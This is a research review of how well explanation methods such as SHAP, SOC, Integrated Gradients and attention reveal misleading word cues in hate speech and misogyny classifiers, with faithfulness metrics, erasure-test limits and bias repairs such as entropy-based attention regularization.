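Gradient finds the most influential token as often as SOC does, although in three of its six successes the margin over the next token is 0.02 or less. Its scores don't show which class a token pushes towards, and it has the right sign for nine of the 14 tokens only because those nine happen to push towards the misogynous class. A developer could use Gradient to find candidate words and then delete them to learn which way they push.

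The numbers aren't enough to rank SHAP against SOC. SHAP would match SOC's six if the two pieces of the slur counted as one word, and its two wrong signs are scores close to zero for "the". SOC gets every sign right, but it has a built-in advantage on this test. The τ values are weak evidence on their own, since a random order of five tokens reaches 0.6 or more about 12% of the time. They also don't reflect errors in the overall level of the scores. SHAP's τ for the David sentence is a perfect 1.0, even though its score for the name is misleading.

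### Later comparisons

Attanasio, Pastor, Chiara Di Bonaventura and Nozza gave the comparison a more formal basis in ferret, their library for evaluating explanations. It measures faithfulness partly by deleting several tokens together. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the chosen class for text $x$, and $r$ the set of tokens that an explanation ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

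Comprehensiveness is high if the predicted probability drops sharply when the chosen tokens are removed, and sufficiency is low if those tokens alone preserve the prediction. The library discards tokens with negative scores, then takes both measurements for the top 10% to 100% of tokens, in steps of 10%, and averages the results. It also measures faithfulness with Kendall's τ, which compares the ranking of tokens by their scores with their ranking by how much deleting each one alone changes the prediction.

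To measure plausibility, ferret compares the highest-scoring tokens with the words that annotators marked as reasons for a label. Intersection over union divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. Token-level F1 combines the share of the explanation's tokens that annotators marked with the share of marked tokens that the explanation includes. The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well the scores rank marked tokens above unmarked ones across all cut-offs.

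These measures can disagree. On the film-review sentence about a "great nap", a version of Integrated Gradients had the highest τ, 0.52, but a comprehensiveness of zero. Attanasio and colleagues preferred SHAP for that sentence, with a τ of 0.43 and a comprehensiveness of 0.41. They then averaged the measures over ten hateful posts from HateXplain, the dataset with annotators' markings. SHAP was the most faithful overall, with a τ of 0.41, and Gradient was the most plausible. SHAP and Gradient had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Gradient may have benefited from the rule about negative scores, because it has no negative scores and so more of the text can be deleted. SOC wasn't in the library, so the comparison covers only half of the 2022 recommendation.

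*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, reversed the 2022 order of SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It tested 16 variants of explanation methods on hate speech classifiers. For BERT and comments that mention race, comprehensiveness was 13.2 for occlusion, 10.7 for Integrated Gradients and 6.0 for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values without the tree of word groups used in 2022. Gradient scored 4.8 when Wang and colleagues used the length of each token's vector of derivatives, and 0.8 when they used the signed average of its components. Occlusion had an advantage because comprehensiveness is also measured by masking tokens. The result for Integrated Gradients is more informative, as it suggests that the method's failure in 2022 may have come from how Nozza's team applied it, perhaps from the baseline, rather than from the method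 itself.

Two studies from 2026 indirectly support the 2022 findings. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that deleting the tokens chosen by Integrated Gradients lowered the model's confidence on HateXplain by 0.72 to 0.74, more than for any of the three other methods. Attention agreed best with the annotators. However, they had trained a separate model for each method to make its explanations match human markings, and they didn't include SHAP. *DMDIntel* (2026) also reports large drops in accuracy for Integrated Gradients on HateXplain, but adds that the method concentrates on a few openly toxic words and misses context. It would therefore work better on a tweet full of slurs than on a subtle one.

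### What people find plausible

The 2022 team judged plausibility by its own expectations, and four other researchers might well have judged differently, because people disagree about which words justify a label. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that HateXplain's annotators agreed on these words with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They argue that reducing the annotators' markings to one majority answer hides reasonable differences.

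The user study closest to the 2022 benchmark contradicts it. In *User‐Based Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Misogyny Detection in Code‐Mixed Hindi–English*, Yadav, Kaushik and McDaid (2026) asked ten people to evaluate three techniques for explaining a misogyny classifier. Participants tried to anticipate the classifier's output, answered what-if questions, and marked the words behind their own predictions. Integrated Gradients was more consistent and plausible. The study was small and used a different language and classifier, but only the benchmark's four authors made the 2022 judgement.

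Neither result provides much evidence about faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), *ICE*, found almost no correlation (below 0.04 in absolute value) between agreement with human markings and faithfulness for three language models judging whether one sentence follows from another. The sample was too small to rule out a weak relationship.

People also seem poor at telling when an explanation deserves trust. Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, had eight participants rate explanations of 100 hate speech classifications. Their trust was almost as high when the classification was wrong as when it was right. Adding SHAP scores to explanations written by a GPT model made them seem slightly more faithful, but didn't help participants identify the faithful ones. But Aziz defined faithful explanations by the words that HateXplain's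 annotators had marked, which is closer to plausibility, though this doesn't affect the result on trust.

An explanation that people find easy to read may not be the most useful to them. In a small study by Wang and colleagues, participants used explanations to judge how much 48 predictions depended on racial bias. They rated a variant of gradient times input the easiest to interpret and attention scores the hardest, but their judgements tracked the measured bias much better when they saw attention scores.

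### The limits of erasure tests

Deleting a word may produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction could change because the text is strange rather than because the word mattered. In the slur tweet, deleting "pu" leaves a piece that normally appears in BERT's input only inside a longer word. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) found that masking words produces inputs unlike ordinary text, and that repeatedly masking important tokens can resemble an adversarial attack, a deliberate attempt to make a model fail. A large drop may then reflect the model's fragility rather than the quality of the explanation. Attanasio and colleagues acknowledge the problem of unnatural inputs in their paper on ferret.

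One reply is to retrain the model on the altered data, as Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They remove the inputs that a method ranks highest, train again and measure how far accuracy falls. The new model has learned from incomplete inputs, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it. But if several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also objects that the retrained model is no longer the one that a developer has deployed.

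Others change the deletion itself. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) replaces deletion with partial masking, which hides more or less of each token's embedding depending on its score. This avoids removing whole words, but it can favour some methods unfairly, according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026). That paper proposes rescaling the scores so that every method retains the same amount of text.

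Basu and Chakraborty instead compare each explanation with random sets of tokens of the same size. They keep the chosen tokens and either delete the rest or replace them with words from other texts. Switching between deletion and replacement can reverse the result. For one Llama model, attention beat the random sets 86% of the time with deletion but only 43% with replacement. With deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, data and method did worse than random tokens. These were generative language models, so the percentages may not apply to BERT, but the 2022 study didn't compare explanations with random tokens or test a second way of removing words.

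The paper includes a partial check for the Ann sentence. Replacing "Ann" with "David" produces an ordinary English sentence and lowers the probability by 0.39, almost exactly as much as deleting the name, so the large effect of "Ann" is unlikely to come from the strangeness of a sentence without a subject.

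## Can explanations expose misleading word cues?

A faithful explanation helps a developer only if it leads to a better classifier. In principle, the developer can use the explanation of a wrong prediction to find a suspicious word, test on many texts whether the classifier often goes wrong on that word, and then change the training data or the training procedure. Attanasio and colleagues flagged and tested words in their benchmark but left repairs to other work. They describe the benchmark as a starting point for debugging and suggest combining it with human evaluation.

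### From a flagged word to a tested pattern

For the tweet "You p*ssy boy", both SHAP and SOC gave the slur more than half the total weight. To see whether the classifier usually misjudges the word, the team looked at all the English test tweets that contain it. The classifier labelled almost every one misogynous. Its false-positive rate on these tweets was 0.93, compared with 0.49 on the whole test set, and the team reports a similar pattern for b*tch and wh*re.

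This comparison doesn't isolate the word's effect, because tweets with the slur may also contain other language that raises the score. Deleting the slur from each non-misogynous tweet would show how many of the false positives it causes. The explanation also added little here, because a slur is an obvious word to check, and a developer can compute a false-positive rate for every common word in the test set without explaining any predictions.

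### An Italian interjection

Italians use "p*rca p*ttana" as a general swear phrase, which contains an insult to women but isn't misogynous in itself. Nozza (2021) came across this problem in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, which tested whether a classifier trained in one language works in another. Nozza took a multilingual version of BERT, pre-trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, and fine-tuned it on English, Spanish or Italian tweets. On Italian tweets about women, the Italian-trained model reached a macro-F1 of 0.808, while the English-trained one reached only 0.449.

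Of the 1,000 Italian test tweets, 294 contained this phrase or a close relative, partly because the organisers had collected tweets by keyword. A model with no Italian training data classified nine of these correctly, while the Italian-trained model got 291 right. Nozza used SOC to explain the predictions for one of them, a complaint about a broken washing machine. The phrase strongly pushed the Italian-trained model's prediction towards harmless, but pushed the prediction of a model trained on English and Spanish towards misogynous.

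Nozza then trained models on data without the interjections, and the English-to-Italian macro-F1 rose from 0.449 to 0.662. The paper doesn't explain how removing them could change a model trained on English tweets, which would contain hardly any Italian swear phrases. If the phrases were also removed from the test tweets, the gain shows how many errors they caused, but not that the model was fixed. Another experiment gives better evidence that such a model can be fixed. Adding 1% of the Italian training tweets, about 25, raised the macro-F1 of a model trained on English and Spanish from 0.440 to 0.660.

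The Italian-trained model's 291 correct answers are less impressive than they look. All 276 test tweets with "p*rca p*ttana" were non-misogynous, so a classifier could get them right by treating the phrase as proof of harmlessness. The 2022 benchmark suggests that Italian training does teach this shortcut. Attanasio and colleagues wrote the sentence "p*rca p*ttana che gran pezzo di f*ga", which they translate as "holy sh*t what a nice piece of *ss". The remark is misogynous, but their Italian classifier gave it a probability of only 0.03. Their deletion tests give the probabilities for four versions:

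| Words kept before "che gran pezzo di f*ga" | Probability of misogyny |
|---|---|
| p*rca p*ttana | 0.03 |
| p*ttana | 0.97 |
| p*rca | 0.83 |
| neither | 0.98 |

The two words have a much larger effect together than separately. Adding "p*ttana" alone to the remark lowers the probability by 0.01, and adding "p*rca" alone lowers it by 0.15. Adding both lowers it by 0.95, about 0.79 more than the sum of the separate drops.

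The recommended methods missed this. SHAP gave "p*rca" −0.69 and "p*ttana" −0.01, and SOC gave them −0.56 and −0.07. SOC's result is unsurprising because the method replaces a word's neighbours, which breaks up the phrase. SHAP's result is odder. If the rest of the sentence stays in place, the four probabilities above give Shapley values of about −0.55 and −0.40, which attribute the effect to both words. The published scores may differ because SHAP also hides the other words, or because of how it groups them. A developer who relied on the published scores might add misogynous tweets containing "p*rca" but not "p*ttana" to the training data and leave the effect of the phrase unchanged.

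Even scores of −0.55 and −0.40 wouldn't show that the two words worked together, because words that worked independently could receive the same scores. A method that scores phrases could show this. In 2021 Nozza used a hierarchical form of SOC that scores sequences of words as well as single words, but the benchmark compared only scores for single tokens.

Testing a suspected shortcut on real tweets can also fail to reveal it. If every tweet with the phrase in the test set is harmless, the shortcut never produces a wrong answer. The classifier would pass, and the developer would find the error only by writing a sentence like the one above.

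### Changing the data

The simplest repair is to remove the cue from the training data. For English tweets about immigrants, a SOC explanation of a misclassified tweet highlighted hashtags, such as #SendThemBack, that the organisers had used to collect the data. When Nozza trained the model without the hashtags, macro-F1 rose from 0.368 to 0.438. A model trained on Italian tweets reached 0.635 on the same English test set, so the hashtags were probably only part of the problem.

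Adding new examples can make false positives more common. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, studied training texts that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the correct label. On posts containing gendered words, including these texts in BERT's training data raised its macro-F1 for detecting sexism from 0.57 to 0.65, but also raised its false-positive rate from 0.16 to 0.37. Many of the edits change the gendered word itself. If replacing "women" is enough to turn a sexist text into a harmless one, the model can learn that the word "women" makes a text sexist. Sen and colleagues recommend mixing different kinds of edits, which reduced the false positives for hate speech.

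### Changing the training procedure

Brendan Kennedy's team, whose SOC code the benchmark used, added a training penalty that lowers the SOC explanation scores of identity terms on a fixed list, so the model learns to rely less on those words. The developer has to know in advance which words belong on the list.

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, proposed a method that needs no list. Entropy-based Attention Regularization (EAR) encourages every token to draw on a wide context. It measures this by the entropy of the token's attention weights, which is highest when the token draws equally on all the tokens in the text. The training loss becomes

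$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C - \alpha \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} H_i^{\ell}, \qquad H_i^{\ell} = -\sum_j a_{ij}^{\ell} \log a_{ij}^{\ell}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classification loss, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. The $a_{ij}^{\ell}$ are the attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over the heads and passed through another softmax. Minimising this loss favours high entropy, so in "Girl, I adore you", the vector for "Girl" should contain more information from "adore".

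The team compared the methods on the English templates from 2019 and on real test tweets. Subgroup AUC is the AUC among templates with the same identity term, averaged over the terms. It is given as a percentage, so random guessing would score 50.

| Training method | Subgroup AUC on templates | Weighted F1 on real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 70.97 | 69.60 |
| SOC-based, full list | 78.11 | 57.39 |
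| SOC-based, "woman" and "women" missing | 68.58 | 51.14 |
| EAR | 80.08 | 70.90 |

SOC-based training improved the results on templates but lowered them by 12 points on real tweets, while EAR improved the template results without that drop. Without "woman" and "women" on its word list, SOC-based training did worse than no repair. But the comparison put SOC-based training at a disadvantage, because those were the only words on Kennedy's 24-word list that occurred in the evaluation data. It might have done better with a list written for misogyny.

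In Italian, EAR raised the subgroup AUC only slightly, from 47.30 to 48.59, which is still just below chance, although the weighted F1 on real tweets rose from 81.57 to 83.29. Wang and colleagues later tested EAR in a study of hate speech classifiers. They measured individual unfairness, which is how much a prediction changes when the text names a different social group. EAR reduced it in half of their comparisons on one dataset but in only 17% on the other, the worst result of any method there. EAR's success on the 2019 templates may therefore not carry over to other data.

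### Attention entropy as a search tool

The EAR team also used attention entropy to find suspicious words. They fine-tuned BERT in the ordinary way, ran all the training tweets through it and averaged the entropy for each word. The words with the lowest averages are those the model processes with the least context. The English list includes "girls", p*ssy, "stupid", "shut" and "trying".

This seems to conflict with the benchmark, in which three of the same four researchers advised against using attention as an explanation. But the benchmark and the word list use attention for different purposes. In the benchmark, the researchers used the maps of a few heads to try to explain one prediction. The word list combines all the heads over thousands of tweets, and it serves only to pick out words for further checks. EAR's results don't depend on attention being a faithful explanation either, since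 the team judged the method by the retrained model's errors.

The slur on the list has passed such a check, because the benchmark found a false-positive rate of 0.93. "Trying" has not passed one and might be noise. The Italian list contains "pezzo" (piece), which also occurs in the benchmark's Italian sentence. Deleting the word from that sentence changes the probability by less than 0.01, so a low average entropy doesn't show that a word mattered in a given text. The team warns that the lists may omit harmful words and include harmless ones.

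The paper on EAR justifies the method partly by describing attention as useful information about a term's importance for the output. This is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's conclusion that attention offers no useful insight into the classification.

### Cues that nobody suspected

The team already had reason to suspect every cue in the benchmark. The 2019 template test had included "woman", Nozza had reported the interjection in 2021, and the team wrote the sentences about Ann and David to look for a stereotype. The benchmark therefore shows that explanations can support an existing suspicion about a cue, but not that they can reveal cues no one suspected.

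Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with images. They planted a misleading cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in X-rays and dog photographs, trained classifiers on the images, and compared explanations from these models with explanations from normal ones. When the researchers knew what to look for, gradient-type methods and Integrated Gradients could reveal the tag and the stripes, but were less effective for the blur. When they looked only at images without the cue, as a developer unaware of it might, no method reliably showed that the model was defective. The methods also raised false alarms about normal models.

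They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the three kinds of explanation helped participants who didn't know about the possible cues. Among those who did know, the only kind that helped was one that measures how much a model relies on a concept the user has named in advance, and it helped only with visible cues.

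*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes a conclusion this broad. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and argues that some may detect unknown cues. Text may also be an easier case than images, because a developer who examines false positives is looking at texts that contain the cue, and a word is easier to notice than a blur in an image.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues in text. They inserted artificial tokens into copies of real examples and set the label according to those tokens. One cue was a single token, one was a token that counted only if another was present, and one was a pair whose order determined the label. BERT learned the cues almost perfectly, so the correct explanation was known. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for comments labelled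 toxic or non-toxic:

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. Bastings and colleagues didn't test SHAP or SOC, but their results are still relevant to the 2022 benchmark's conclusions. The best method in their tests ranks tokens exactly as the benchmark's Gradient does, and the zero baseline that performed so badly is the one the benchmark used for Integrated Gradients.

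The Italian sentence fits this pattern. Gradient gave its two highest scores to "p*rca" (0.17) and "p*ttana" (0.15), though "f*ga" was close behind at 0.13. Attanasio and colleagues dismissed these scores, but the scores were a better guide to the phrase than SHAP's. A developer still couldn't learn from them that the words work as a pair, and Bastings and colleagues note that scores of this kind don't reveal interactions. Planted tokens are also easier to detect than real cues, because they determine the label, while a word like "lady" only makes one label more likely.

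### Finding biased predictions and choosing fairer models

Wang and colleagues ran the largest test of the whole argument. They tested BERT, a related model called RoBERTa, and three small generative language models on two sets of online comments that mention race, gender or religion. For each prediction, they took the largest absolute attribution score among the words that name a group. They then calculated how closely this score tracked individual unfairness.

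For comments about race, the correlation for BERT was 0.66 for the absolute effect of masking a word, 0.62 for attention, 0.50 for the length-based version of Gradient and only 0.21 for KernelSHAP. For the generative model Qwen3-4B, the best correlation was 0.32, and KernelSHAP's was 0.02. These results support using explanations to find biased predictions but not the benchmark's choice of methods, although the benchmark used a different version of SHAP. Wang and colleagues also found no clear link between a method's faithfulness and its ability to detect bias, so the erasure test may not be the right way to choose a method for this purpose.

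The procedure needs a list of group words, though not a complete one. For gender, a few pronouns worked almost as well as 222 words for each gender. But a developer with such a list could also swap the words and measure the change in the prediction directly. Wang and colleagues removed comments with slurs for social groups, so their results don't cover cues like the one in "You p*ssy boy".

Explanations were much less useful for choosing between models. The researchers ranked differently trained models by their average explanation scores on group words, and checked the ranking against individual unfairness on new comments. No explanation method consistently matched simply measuring unfairness on 200 to 500 validation comments. For the generative models, this direct measurement ranked the candidates perfectly. Explanations probably fell short because training a model to be fairer also changes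 how its explanations behave, so scores from two models are no longer comparable.

Explanations did help during training. As Kennedy's team had done with SOC, Wang and colleagues penalised high scores on group words, and they got the best overall results with attention and a version of gradient times input. Fairness improved on many measures, though not all, with little loss of accuracy. When they used Integrated Gradients on comments about race, the gap between groups in false-negative rates fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, but the gap in false-positive rates rose from 1.0 to 3.3. A platform worried about flagging harmless posts would have to check the false-positive gap before adopting this method.

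### Explanations from language models

A developer could also prompt a language model to check whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B check whether stereotypes had influenced its own predictions on 4,000 comments about race. It flagged only 86, and these were less unfair on average (0.07 points) than the rest (2.59). The much larger GPT-OSS-120B did better on the same predictions, with averages of 4.42 for those it flagged and 2.35 for the others. Flagging the half with the highest Gradient scores on group words separated more unfair predictions from less unfair ones far more clearly, with averages of 5.02 and 0.09. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason to test their answers before relying on them.

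Labadie-Tamayo, Böck and colleagues (2025), in *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark*, built the explanation into a sexism classifier. A Llama language model estimates how well each of 132 adjectives, such as "demeaning" and "stereotyping", describes a tweet, and a small network predicts the label from those estimates. The system came 105th in the competition's yes-or-no evaluation for English and Spanish, while the team's ordinary fine-tuned Transformer came 18th. A hybrid that also uses a Transformer's vector for the text came 21st, but the adjectives don't explain that vector.

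The adjectives describe a tweet's tone but don't identify the word responsible. If "woman" alone raised Llama's estimate for "demeaning", the estimate wouldn't show that misleading cue, and a developer would have to delete words from Llama's input to find it.
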